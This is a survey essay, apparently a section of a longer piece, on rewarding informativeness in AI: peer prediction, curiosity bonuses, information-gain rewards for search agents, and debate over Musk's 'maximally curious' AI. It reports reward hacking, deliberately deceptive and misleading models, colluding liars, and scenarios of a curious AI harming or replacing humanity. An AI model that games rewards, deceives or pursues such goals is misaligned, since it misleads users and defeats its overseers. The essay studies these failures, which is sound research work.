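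They then altered human reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and measured how the scores changed. The first three changes in the table remove information, so the score should fall if the measure is good. The others keep the content or add empty sentences, so the score should not rise. All figures are in standard deviations.

| Change to the review | GPT-4o as grader | GEM | GEM-S |
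|---|---|---|---|
| Every other sentence deleted | −1.29 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| GPT-4o fills the gaps after the deletion | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.21 |
| New review written from the abstract alone | +0.72 | −0.19 | −0.57 |
| Rephrased by GPT-4o | +0.19 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Rephrased by Llama 3.1 | +0.10 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Meaningless sentences added | +0.11 | −0.06 | −0.07 |

The review that another language model wrote from the abstract alone is the closest to a trivial truth. GPT-4o rated it above reviews by people who had access to the whole paper, whereas GEM-S penalised it more than any other change. But these alterations were fixed, and neither Xu and colleagues nor the developers of Core trained a model to maximise their measure.

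The baseline determines which statements count as uninformative. When Xu and colleagues used GEM to score reviews by various language models, several large models scored higher than the average human reviewer, even when the baseline included the abstract. Once the baseline also included the strengths and weaknesses that the papers' authors had stated, the human reviewers scored highest. Much of the models' lead probably came from repeating the authors' claims.

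### Training a model on its peers' answers

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses a similar score to train language models. Several models, called participants, answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer with and without seeing a second participant's answer. The second participant's reward is the change its answer makes to the log probability, and the process repeats for other pairs. Before either estimate, the expert sees the first participant's answers to three earlier questions. This should reduce the credit for a constant style, which the expert can already predict.

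Qiu and colleagues extend the existing theory in two ways. They prove that, if all participants and experts share the same prior beliefs, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher reward. They also prove that, without this assumption, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium if the pools of participants and experts are large and varied enough.

The required pool size depends on the number of possible answers, so it is enormous for free text. For text of up to about 1,000 characters, the formula gives almost 80,000 participants and the same number of experts, even if the tolerated gain from lying is as large as the bound on how much beliefs vary. Smaller pools may also work, because the formula gives a sufficient size, not a necessary one. But the experiments used no more than six participants, so evidence that the method works in practice has to come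 from their results.

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions on subjects from mathematics to law and hid the correct answers. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive. The expert, SmolLM-135M, was about sixty times smaller. Qiu and colleagues first made a Llama model deceptive by fine-tuning it on 50,000 false answers. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score.

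This restored most of the accuracy that the deceptive fine-tuning had removed. It also worked better than training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge. But three of the four participants were honest copies of the same model, so the score mainly had to separate their answers from those of a single liar. The pairs were also fixed before training, which gave the model little chance to find answers that exploit the score. The same training changed an ordinary Llama model little, so there is no evidence that the method teaches a model facts it did not know.

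Small experts can have an advantage over large ones. Qiu and colleagues used experts with 135 million to 7 billion parameters to compare honest and deceptive versions of models with 2 to 27 billion. Models that graded answers directly did worse than chance when the deceptive participants were 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction generally became more reliable as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the expert. The proposed explanation is that an expert that can't solve a problem relies heavily on the answer it reads, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and receives a lower reward.

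However, the advantage is not consistent. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the models used, where chance is 50%. The highest figure came from a test with a 7-billion-parameter expert and 1.5-billion-parameter participants.

### Do the models agree on the truth?

The main objection to this method is that models can predict one another's answers for reasons other than truth. Two models that learned the same superstition about broken mirrors would each earn a reward for repeating it.

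Qiu and colleagues address a narrower version of this objection, that the score might only measure how closely an answer resembles those of an honest majority. They tested Mistral, Llama and Gemma models, which come from three different developers, with equal numbers of honest and deceptive versions so that neither side had a majority. Small experts again did better at telling honest answers from deceptive ones. The same was true with MisleadLM, a model that learned to mislead people during reinforcement learning from human feedback, without being instructed to.

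These results are evidence against the simplest majority explanation, but they don't rule out shared errors. Models from different developers learn from much of the same text, and an honest model can repeat a common mistake. The tests were about which model was trying to deceive, not whether an honest model is right.

The score can fail when half or more of the participants are deceptive. In a test with four copies of Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral expert, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but when two or three copies were deceptive, they scored above the honest ones. With a smaller expert, SmolLM-360M, honest copies still scored higher when two copies were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover participants who lie individually, and the paper describes collusion as an open problem. Xu and colleagues concede a related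 weakness in GEM, which would unfairly favour GPT-4o if GPT-4o had written all the reviews used for comparison.

The most direct evidence on shared errors comes from Qiu and colleagues, who compared the scores with correct answers for four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using experts and judges of different sizes. The table shows the correlation between each score and whether the answer was right.

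| Parameters in the expert or judge | Peer prediction | Direct grading |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Peer prediction was better with small models, but direct grading by the largest judge was the best method overall. With the largest expert, wrong answers tended to earn higher peer-prediction scores than right ones. Qiu and colleagues say that all the correlations are low because they compare a continuous score with a yes/no outcome. This can explain only part of the result. If scores followed a bell curve and perfectly separated equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the correlation would still be about 0.8, and this kind of comparison can't turn a positive relationship negative.

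Averaging over whole subjects gives a stronger overall correlation of 0.50 between scores and accuracy, but the correlation ranges from 0.82 in biology and 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Models are likely to repeat the same popular mistakes about general knowledge, which could explain the negative correlation, though the experiment does not identify the cause. General knowledge, where the score was least reliable, is also the subject on Qiu and colleagues' list that is closest to the factual questions in the earlier sections.

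We also don't know whether peer prediction would reduce filler in long answers. Qiu and colleagues tested deception and differences in ability, but not deliberately vague or padded answers. A precise count of a bridge's rivets would earn little if no other model mentioned rivets. But if every model that knows nothing about Leon Wildes explains immigration law instead, one model's filler could help predict another's and earn a reward. Adding background on immigration law to the expert's baseline, as GEM-S does with abstracts, would remove some of this reward, but someone would have to anticipate the filler for each question.

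## Curiosity bonuses: the noisy television, the dark room and the "maximally curious" AI

Peer prediction rewards a model for helping to predict what other models will say. A curiosity bonus instead depends on how well a system predicts what it is about to observe. Researchers devised such bonuses for agents, which are systems that act in an environment such as a maze or a video game. An agent may wander for a long time without earning an ordinary reward, and the bonus gives it a reason to explore in the meantime. The bonus requires no answer key or peers, because the agent soon observes whether each prediction was right.

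### Prediction errors and the noisy television

The simplest curiosity bonus pays for surprise:

1. A predictor, usually a neural network, takes the current state and the agent's chosen action, and gives a probability for everything the agent might observe next.
2. The agent acts and observes the result.
3. The bonus is the result's surprisal, −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the predictor gave it.
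4. The predictor trains on the result, and the policy trains to repeat actions that earned a large bonus.

The predictor is rarely wrong in a corridor the agent has walked a hundred times, so the bonus there is close to zero and the agent gets a larger one by opening a new door. *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) traces this method back at least to a 1991 paper by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda and colleagues tested it in 54 games and simulated environments with no other reward, and the agents often made progress in the games anyway.

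But an outcome can be surprising either because the predictor hasn't learned how the environment works or because the outcome is random, in which case further learning won't help. Surprisal doesn't distinguish between the two. Burda and colleagues demonstrated this by putting a television in a simulated maze and giving the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The predictor could never learn what would come on next, so the bonus for changing channels never ran out. Agents learned to reach the maze's goal much more slowly than they did without the television, though some got there after long training. A full description of each random picture would have been true, detailed and very surprising, but it wouldn't have helped the agent find the goal.

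### The dark room

A developer might try to avoid this by reversing the sign and rewarding accurate predictions. The bonus is then log₂ p, which is 0 for an outcome the predictor was certain of and negative for any other. An agent can get the highest possible score by finding a dark, silent room, or darkening one if it can change its surroundings, and staying there. Its prediction that the room will stay dark is true and certain, but as worthless as "it is a structure".

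The name "dark room" comes from a dispute in neuroscience. Karl Friston proposed that brains work to minimise surprise, and critics asked why animals don't then look for dark rooms. Friston, Thornton and Clark answered in 2012 that surprise depends on what an animal expects, so an animal that expects food and daylight would find a dark room surprising. On this account, the animal's needs are part of its expectations. A developer who copied the idea would have to specify what an AI system should expect to find, which is much like specifying what it should want.

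### Paying for improvement

Schmidhuber proposed a different bonus, also in 1991, that pays for improvement in prediction. He later described it in terms of compression. A good predictor can also compress data, because an outcome with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. Let h be everything the agent has observed so far, and L the number of bits a predictor needs to store it. Compression progress is

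bonus = L(h, old predictor) − L(h, new predictor)

Suppose the agent has seen 100 coin flips that alternate between heads and tails. A predictor that treats them as random needs 100 bits to encode them. If it then notices the pattern, it needs only enough bits to describe the rule, say 10. The agent gets a reward of 90 bits for the discovery and almost nothing for the next 100 alternating flips.

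A simpler version, usually called learning progress, looks only at the latest observation, s:

bonus = log₂ p(s | predictor after learning from s) − log₂ p(s | predictor before)

Bayesian information gain measures the change in beliefs instead of the change in predictions. The system assigns a probability to each hypothesis θ (theta) about how its environment works, and updates these probabilities when it observes s. The size of the change is the Bayesian surprise:

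bonus = Σ p(θ|s) log₂ [p(θ|s) / p(θ)]

The average of this over the outcomes the system considers possible is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about θ, or information gain. This is the mutual information that peer prediction uses, with the facts about the environment in place of the peer's report.

Bayesian surprise and information gain can differ for a single observation. Suppose a system is 90% sure that a coin is fair and sees a 10% chance that it has two heads. After three heads in a row, it should be 53% sure that the coin is fair. The Bayesian surprise is 0.65 bits, but the system's uncertainty has risen from 0.47 to 1.00 bits, so the information gain is negative. The choice of measure matters more when developers reward changes of belief in search and science, which the next section covers.

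Elmoznino and colleagues treat average information gain as the ideal curiosity bonus, because earlier work showed that maximising it is the best way to learn how an environment works. But to calculate it, the system has to represent every possible environment and update the probability of each, which is rarely feasible outside small, artificial problems.

### What the bonuses pay over time

Suppose an agent can watch either of two coins, one fair and one that always lands heads. At the start, the agent treats every possible frequency of heads as equally likely. After seeing h heads in n flips of a coin, it uses Bayes' rule to give heads a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2) on that coin's next flip. The table shows the average bonus in bits.

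| Bonus | Fair coin: flip 1 | Flip 10 | Flip 100 | Constant coin: flip 1 | Flip 10 | Flip 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Prediction accuracy | −1.00 | −1.06 | −1.01 | −1.00 | −0.14 | −0.01 |
| Learning progress | 0.42 | 0.13 | 0.014 | 0.42 | 0.012 | under 0.001 |
| Information gain | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.007 | 0.28 | 0.006 | under 0.001 |

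A reward for prediction error gives the agent about 1 bit for every flip of the fair coin, however long it watches. Over 10,000 flips, the total is about 10,000 bits for the fair coin and 13 for the constant one, so the agent stays with the fair coin. A reward for accuracy keeps it with the constant coin. Rewards for learning progress or information gain shrink for both coins, so an agent that has learned what it can from them does better by leaving. These rewards last longer for the fair coin because it takes many flips to tell a fair coin from a slightly biased one.

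On the fair coin, learning progress gives roughly twice the reward that information gain does. After each flip, the predictor shifts slightly toward that outcome, which makes the flip look more predictable in hindsight than it was.

Neither repair accounts for whether the knowledge is worth having. Suppose the agent finds a library of printed random digits. Unlike the television, the books don't change, so a system with enough memory can learn them. Each digit it learns reduces its uncertainty about the library by 3.3 bits, so a book of a million digits yields a bonus of 3.3 million bits. Information gain depends on what θ includes. If θ includes every fact about the environment, the agent can earn the bonus by memorising useless ones, as in the rivet problem.

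### Getting the bonus from an in-context learner

Learning progress is also slow to compute, because the predictor has to retrain after each observation. A sequence model such as a language model can improve its predictions without retraining, through in-context learning. If its prompt contains several examples of a pattern, it predicts the next one better. In June 2026, Elmoznino and colleagues at Google examined whether such a model's predictions could provide a curiosity bonus that matches information gain.

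In general, they can't. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that for any bonus calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions, there is an environment in which its average differs from information gain. The proof covers environments that are partly random and in which one state influences the next. They examine three bonuses:

- **Surprisal.** Its average is the information gain plus the environment's own randomness. The second part never shrinks, which is why the television keeps paying.
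- **Learning progress.** The model would have to predict the latest event again, this time counting the event itself as evidence. An in-context learner can't generally do this, because it only predicts what comes next.
- **Help with later predictions.** This new bonus measures how much an observation s improves the prediction of every later observation s′ in the episode: Σ [log p(s′ | history) − log p(s′ | history with s hidden)].

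The third bonus has two errors. First, an observation can help predict the next one even if the agent learns nothing lasting from it. A chess player who knows all the rules still needs to see the current position to predict the next, so the bonus would reward every glance at the board. This error remains however long the episode lasts. Second, later observations may reveal the same facts as s, which reduces the credit s receives. This error disappears as the episode gets longer.

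The bonuses work much better when each result depends only on the agent's action and on fixed hidden facts. Looking up entries in an unchanging archive meets this condition, but a conversation does not, because each reply depends on what came before. When the condition holds, the glance-at-the-board error disappears, and the new bonus approaches information gain from below as the episode gets longer. Learning progress also becomes computable. The software adds an imaginary repeat of the action to the model's context and computes the probability of the same result. The learning-progress bonus overestimates information gain, as it does for the fair coin, and its error disappears only as the information gain itself approaches zero.

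Elmoznino and colleagues tested this in three environments that meet the condition. In the first, an agent chose where to measure an unknown function, and the measurements were noisier on some tiles of a checkerboard than on others. Agents trained on learning progress or the new bonus did as well as agents trained directly on how accurately the function could be reconstructed. The surprisal agent chose to measure on the noisy tiles and did significantly worse than an agent that measured at random. As training continued, its reward rose while its measurements became less useful.

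The second environment was the code-breaking game Mastermind. With accurate feedback, the surprisal agent was close to optimal, because the game contained no randomness. In another version, including one particular colour in a guess corrupted the feedback. The surprisal agent then did worse than random guessing, while the other two bonuses still worked well. Results were similar in the third environment, a game about discovering how potions transform stones.

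These are small artificial problems, and the researchers trained each predictor on many examples of the same kind of problem. Large language models are often poorly calibrated. A predictor trained on random exploration may also become less accurate when an agent chooses its observations deliberately. If the predictor is wrong about how much an observation should change its beliefs, the bonus will be wrong too.

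### Bonuses for unlikely text

Many language-model methods described as "curiosity" do something else. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that several of them reward a model for writing text to which it assigns low probability, and have no predictor that learns about the world. Schmidhuber is one of the paper's six authors, so the paper is partly a defence of a definition he helped create.

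Their first example is CDE (Curiosity-Driven Exploration), which adds a bonus based on the perplexity of each response. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per token (a word or part of a word), so it is high when the model was unlikely to write the response. CoVo combines a similar bonus with a reward for consistency between the model's lines of reasoning. Both signals come from the model's own output. As training makes a phrase more likely, the bonus for it falls, but the model may have learned nothing about the phrase's subject.

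A model rewarded only with a perplexity bonus can score highly by writing random tokens. Tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 have an average surprisal of at least 15.6 bits, whatever the model predicts, and sensible text has far less. Developers therefore need another reward to keep the text correct and readable. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that encouraging varied output can be useful, for example by broadening a search or helping a model that is stuck. They object to calling this curiosity, because variation in what a model writes can't show how the world would respond.

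They set four conditions for a curious agent. It must predict how its environment responds to its actions, improve those predictions from what it observes, choose actions partly to learn from them, and keep what it learned after the text leaves its context. Each condition can be tested. For the last, a tester clears the context and checks that the agent's predictions are still accurate, then deletes its stored knowledge and checks that the accuracy disappears.

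WorldLLM is their example of a system that meets all four. It keeps hypotheses, written in ordinary language, about how its environment behaves, and a language model revises them as results come in. The agent earns a bonus for actions whose results the hypotheses predict badly. The developers also tried rewarding learning progress, but this worked less well because progress was hard to estimate. WorldLLM's learner therefore improves, but its best-performing bonus still rewards prediction error, so in an environment with a noisy television it could presumably fail in the same way as the 2018 agents.

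One objection to this argument is that an in-context learner already improves its predictions as observations accumulate. Amayuelas and colleagues agree that this can satisfy the first two conditions. But ordinary language-model agents don't choose their actions to improve those predictions, and they lose the improvement when the observations leave the context. Elmoznino and colleagues' agents do choose actions to improve their predictions, but Amayuelas and colleagues note that these agents don't retain what they learn.

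### Musk's "maximally curious" AI

In July 2023, Elon Musk, who had recently founded the AI company xAI, said in an online talk that the safest way to build advanced AI was to make it "maximally curious and truth-seeking", as Shin reported in *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I.* (2023).

Scott Alexander's blog post *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023) quotes Elon Musk's reasoning at length. Musk said he would pause the development of superintelligent AI if he could, but he didn't think this was realistic, so someone has to decide what such a system should want. He thought that programming it with a morality raised the question of whose morality, and he worried that an AI trained to follow a moral code might flip to the exact opposite. He argued that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would have its own reason to protect people, because humanity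 is more interesting than its absence, and probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system together. Musk called this the best idea he had, but did not claim to have proved it.

The theory gives the argument some support. An agent rewarded for learning loses a source of future rewards when it destroys something it doesn't yet understand, and understanding human societies would take a long time.

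Alexander sympathises with Musk's motives but thinks the plan would fail. Training can only reward behaviour that looks curious, such as finding lost Mayan cities or sending probes to Neptune's moons, and many different goals would produce that behaviour. An AI might learn to maximise its knowledge of every atom in the solar system, weighted by how interesting people find it. Once powerful enough, it could empty the solar system, because it would then know every fact about what was left. Or it might learn to seek complexity as information theory defines it. Random noise is more complex than people by that standard, so the AI might replace people with noise. Alexander admits that this is exaggerated, but he expects most formal definitions of curiosity to have a very boring solution like these.

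The emptied solar system is an example of the dark-room problem, and the noise is an example of the noisy-television problem. Rewards for learning progress or information gain handle the noise fairly well, because an agent that knows a source is random has nothing more to learn from it. A fixed random pattern, such as the library of digits, is harder to rule out.

Whether a bonus for information gain would reward emptying the solar system depends on what the agent is supposed to learn about. Suppose a coin lies in a closed drawer. The agent can look at it, or it can replace it, without looking, with another coin placed heads up. If the bonus rewards reduced uncertainty about what is in the drawer now, both actions earn 1 bit. If it rewards reduced uncertainty about how the original coin was lying, only looking earns anything. Elmoznino and colleagues use the second kind of definition. They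 measure information gain about facts that stay fixed throughout an episode, so destroying things would not count as learning about them. But a developer who wants an AI to understand the present world might easily choose the first.

Alexander also objects that an AI could be curious in the way Musk intended without benefiting people, just as scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. An AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, or keep half of humanity miserable as a control group. It might also scan people and study simulations of them that take little computing power. And once it had learned enough about human flourishing, it would want to study something else. The repairs to the curiosity bonus make this last problem worse. They draw an agent away from the television by shrinking the bonus as it learns, so the bonus for observing people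 would also shrink.

### Curiosity as a means to other goals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building superintelligent AI with current methods would be catastrophic, questions whether such a system would be curious at all. If Anyone Builds It's *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of an online supplement to a book by MIRI's leaders, accepts that any capable system must investigate things it doesn't understand. But it doesn't need to enjoy doing so. It can estimate the value of information, which in decision theory is

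value = expected result of the best choice after learning − expected result of the best choice now

A human might dig up an odd patch of soil out of curiosity and find treasure. A system without a drive for curiosity could notice that such investigations are sometimes useful, and make them when they take few resources. MIRI considers this the most likely way for a superintelligence to explore, though not a certain one. It thinks that even a superintelligence that started with a drive for curiosity might replace that drive with this more efficient strategy.

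The value of information avoids the worthless solutions better than any of the bonuses. Random pictures, printed digits and the number of rivets in a bridge are worth nothing to a tourist, because learning them would not change what the tourist does. Staying in a dark room is also worthless if there are better choices to discover outside it. But calculating the value of information requires a goal, because without one there is no way to say which result is best. Musk proposed curiosity to avoid choosing a morality for the AI, and this method would require making that choice after all.

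MIRI also disputes the claim that an AI would keep people because they are interesting. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that humanity would have to be more interesting than anything else an AI could make from the same matter and energy, including other minds, and not just more interesting than rocks. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, also from If Anyone Builds It, makes the same argument about an AI that values truth, since happy and free people are not an efficient way to produce truth.

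The second of those pages adds that developers don't know how to give an AI a specific desire. It cites xAI's chatbot Grok, which in 2025 called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations after being told not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Musk said that adjusting the instructions had not solved the problem and that the cause lay deeper in the model. The episode is good evidence that telling a chatbot to seek the truth doesn't make it do so, but weaker evidence about curiosity, because an instruction is not a training reward.

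### What Musk has said since

Musk defended the idea again on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that xAI's mission is to understand the universe, which requires curiosity and truth-seeking, and that an AI with this mission would want to see how humanity develops. He also went further than in 2023, arguing that because nothing can understand the universe without intelligence and, in his view, consciousness, the AI should want to spread both and preserve many kinds of each.

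Patel asked why an AI would not find something else more interesting than humans. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would free up resources for only a few more robots, all identical, and would lose the information humanity contains. Carnap and Bar-Hillel's measure supports part of this, since an exact copy adds no information. But as Patel pointed out, an AI could make a million different kinds of robot. Musk's argument might still give the AI a reason to keep some humans, though not necessarily to keep many or to let them live well.

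Patel also objected that scientists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, so seeking the truth in physics doesn't guarantee good values. Musk answered that the scientists may have had no way to escape those systems. He conceded that his claims about Grok were only probable, and said that trying was better than not trying. He also said he would tell Grok not to forget to expand human consciousness, a separate goal he would not need to add if curiosity were sure to produce it. He does not expect people to stay in control of AI vastly more intelligent than they are.

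When Patel raised reward hacking, Musk proposed testing an AI's designs and theories against physical reality, and building tools to trace errors and deception inside the model. A physical test can expose a false theory or a faulty rocket engine, but it would not detect an AI that earned its curiosity bonus by memorising random digits, because everything the AI learned would be true.

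## Knowledge-gain bonuses: search agents and automated discovery

Curiosity bonuses reward an agent for improving its predictions about an environment. Developers have applied a similar idea to text, rewarding a search, a paragraph or a data analysis for changing what a reader or a language model believes. This works better when the developers know the right answer during training, because the reward can then be positive when a belief moves towards the answer and negative when it moves away. Without the answer, the reward can only measure how far the belief moved.

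### Paying a search agent for each step

A search agent is a language model that runs several searches and reads the results before it answers a question. Developers usually reward only the final answer, based on how closely its words match the reference answer. If every sampled attempt at a question is wrong, GRPO produces no training signal. A good search in a failed attempt also gets no credit.

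Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-based Policy Optimization*, add a reward for each step. Their method, IGPO, has four parts:

1. After each search, the software takes everything the agent has written and read so far, and appends a line stating that there is now enough information, followed by the correct answer.
2. It calculates the probability that the model would have given to each token of that answer, and takes the geometric mean so that long answers don't score lower than short ones.
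3. The reward for the search is this probability minus the probability before the search.
4. The final answer earns the usual reward for matching the reference, or a penalty if its format is wrong.

Suppose an agent has to find out who designed a bridge, and initially gives the right name a probability of 0.10.

| Step | Probability afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Searches for the question in other words | 0.10 | 0 |
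| Finds a newspaper report that names the engineer | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Finds a second report | 0.60 | 0.05 |

The rewards add up to 0.50, the final probability minus the initial one. The values in between cancel out, so the agent can't earn more by splitting one search into several or by losing confidence and regaining it. A page about the bridge's rivets should earn nothing, even if it is true and detailed, because it doesn't make the engineer's name more probable.

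Empty steps can lower an attempt's score. Before updating the model, IGPO subtracts the average reward of all steps in the group, then credits each step with its own result and those of all later steps. If the average is 0.2, an empty step, such as restating the question, counts as −0.2 before scaling. But if the average is negative, perhaps because many attempts had the wrong format, empty steps count as gains, which rewards the agent for stalling.

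Wang, Dai and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 to use Google search for up to ten turns. The table shows average scores on seven question sets, where 100 means every answer matches the reference exactly.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 32.3 | 51.9 |
| Information gain only | 34.4 | 52.8 |
| Both | 47.6 | 58.7 |

The best earlier search agent in the comparison had a published score of 53.9. The smaller model gained more from the combined reward, probably because it more often got every attempt at a question wrong. For both model sizes, rewarding only information gain worked better than rewarding only the final answer on the four question sets that require combining several facts, and worse on the other three.

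### Can the agent earn the reward by guessing?

Since training on information gain alone didn't collapse, Wang, Dai and colleagues conclude that their reward is not subject to reward hacking. Their evidence doesn't establish this, because an agent could keep its accuracy while becoming overconfident.

Rewarding a search agent for raising the probability of the correct answer gives it a reason to drop justified doubt. Each step includes the agent's own reasoning, so the agent can change an answer's probability by writing down a guess. Suppose it is 60% sure that one engineer designed a bridge and 40% sure that another did, and these figures are accurate. If it leaves the question open, it gives the right name an average probability of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If it writes that the first engineer must be the designer and becomes certain of it, the average is 0.60. The agent therefore earns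 0.08 more on average by dropping its doubt. Under the Brier score, it would do better on average by keeping it.

*CIGPO* (2026) uses a reward that should prevent this. A frozen copy of the original model calculates the probability of the correct answer from the question and the evidence the agent has read, so the agent's own guesses should have no effect. The paper gives a different reason for freezing the copy. The agent's probabilities shift during training, so using them would give the same search different rewards at different times. *CIGPO* also measures the gain in logarithms, which changes which searches earn the most reward. Raising the answer's probability from 0.1% to 1% earns 2.3 (in natural logarithms), more than the 1.7 for raising it from 10% to 55%.

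*IG-Search* (2026) addresses a similar problem by comparing the effect of real search results with that of random ones. If the agent's reasoning is the same in both cases, any confidence that comes from the reasoning alone should cancel out. *Information Gain-based Rollout Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses the gain to decide which unfinished searches to extend, so that more of the training budget goes to promising ones.

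### StepSearch and the penalty for repetition

*StepSearch* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) rewards the agent for finding the right documents instead of for becoming more confident. Each training question comes with a list of the documents needed to answer it. After each search, the software measures how similar the results are to each listed document, based on shared words. The agent's reward is its improvement over its best previous match for each document, averaged over the list, so finding the same page again earns nothing.

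The agent also receives a redundancy penalty equal to the share of the results it has already retrieved. Wang, Zheng and colleagues added this after noticing that agents kept repeating searches to confirm what they had found.

For example, suppose a question needs two documents, and the agent's best matches so far are 0.2 and 0.6. A new search scores 0.7 and 0.5. The improvements are 0.5 and 0, so the average gain is 0.25. If one of the three results is a page the agent has seen before, the penalty is 0.33 and the search earns −0.08, even though it improved the match for the first document. The gains over a whole attempt can total at most 1, while the penalty for a single search can reach 1.

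The experiments tested the gain and the penalty separately. The table gives the average score, calculated from the reported results, on four sets of questions that require several facts. The larger model also received a reward for writing search queries similar to reference queries.

| Step rewards | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 25.4 | 41.9 |
| Penalty only | 28.3 | 43.3 |
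| Gain only | 38.6 | 41.2 |
| Both | 39.9 | 46.0 |

The gain accounted for nearly all of the smaller model's improvement, but it helped the larger model only when combined with the penalty. This could mean that the larger model already searched well and its main weakness was repetition, but each figure seems to come from a single training run.

*PiCA* (2026) penalises length instead of repetition, because adding up step rewards may lead to reward hacking. From the third search onward, each search incurs a penalty that is either fixed or grows exponentially, depending on the settings. This discourages padding but also lowers the reward for questions that need ten searches.

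Word overlap is a weaker test of usefulness than the answer's probability. A page that shares most of its vocabulary with a listed document but omits the crucial name would score higher than a page that includes the name but is otherwise worded differently. Both methods also need an answer key. Wang, Dai and colleagues acknowledge that this limits IGPO's use on open-ended tasks.

### Rewarding a text by what its reader can predict

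A whole paragraph can't be compared with a single correct answer, but someone who has read it can answer questions that have one. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) based a reward on this in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They had a model write paragraphs on the subjects of quiz questions from TriviaQA. A reader then saw each paragraph with its question and assigned a probability to each possible answer. The model's reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct answer.

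The invented bridge shows how this reward applies to trivial truths. Suppose the question is which of eight decades the bridge opened in, and a reader without useful information considers each decade equally likely. Given the model's evidence, the 1930s are 95% likely. The last column is the average reward in bits.

| What the paragraph states | Reader's probability for the 1930s | Average reward |
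|---|---|---|
| It is a structure | 12.5% | −3.00 |
| The exact number of rivets | 12.5% | −3.00 |
| It opened in the 1930s, with 95% confidence | 95% | −0.43 |
| It certainly opened in the 1930s | 99.9% | −0.64 |

Obvious or irrelevant statements earn no more reward than an empty response, and an honest expression of uncertainty earns more than unjustified confidence. The reward needs no separate judge of relevance, because the question determines which facts help.

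Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, first teaching it to express confidence. They sampled many paragraphs on each subject and had another model summarise them, attaching a confidence to each claim according to how often it appeared. They then trained Llama to write such summaries. In the second stage, they used reinforcement learning based on the reader's forecasts. Human readers would have been too slow and expensive, so one small model extracted the possible answers from each paragraph and another assigned their probabilities.

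Band and colleagues compared the new model with a version of the same Llama model trained only to give correct answers. Readers' forecasts were much better calibrated with the new model, and about as accurate or more accurate. This held for human readers and for readers simulated by language models. With simulated readers, it also held on science questions unlike those used in training.

Band and colleagues then asked for biographies of 500 people and checked them claim by claim. The new model was more accurate and better calibrated. But it had beaten the model trained for correctness even before reinforcement learning. They attribute this to a larger share of claims that were less "precise" but still correct. A sample biography of the racing-car designer Rory Byrne gives 75% confidence that he was a chief designer for teams such as Ferrari, but describes his "profound impact" on Formula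 1 cars as "certain".

The reader-based reward neither encourages nor discourages that last statement, because filler that leaves the forecast unchanged doesn't affect the model's score. The reward also doesn't account for what a real user already knows, because Band and colleagues told readers to ignore their own knowledge. Quiz questions determined which facts counted as relevant, and Band and colleagues suggest that future work use questions closer to the decisions people actually make.

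Later methods have used parts of this design. RLCR applies the Brier score directly to a short answer's stated confidence, so it needs no reader. *s3* (2025) keeps a reader but not the forecasts. It rewards a search agent based on the answer a frozen model gives from the documents the agent collected.

### AutoDiscovery: looking for surprises in data

A scientist exploring a new dataset has no answer key, but a reward can still measure whether a result changed someone's mind. *InfoPO* (2026) applies this idea to assistants that must ask users for missing details. It hides the user's reply and measures how much the assistant's next action changes. But a misleading reply can change that action as much as a helpful one. *InfoPO* combines this reward with one for completing the task.

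*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) rewards changes of belief, with no task reward. The system, developed at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, receives a dataset but no research question. Language models propose an experiment, state a hypothesis about its outcome, write and run the code, and review the results. The system uses the reward only to choose which line of research to pursue next, not to train the models.

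To measure belief, the system prompts GPT-4o to judge whether the hypothesis is true, 30 times without the results and 30 times with them. Suppose 24 of the first 30 answers are "true". The system starts with one imaginary vote for each side, so the initial belief is 25/32, or 0.78. If only 3 of the later 30 answers are "true", the combined votes give a belief of 28/62, or 0.45. The system calculates the Bayesian surprise from these votes, but in the original version the search reward is 1 if the average belief crosses 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so this hypothesis gets a reward of 1. If 8 of the later answers had been "true", the final belief would have been 0.53 and the reward would have been 0.

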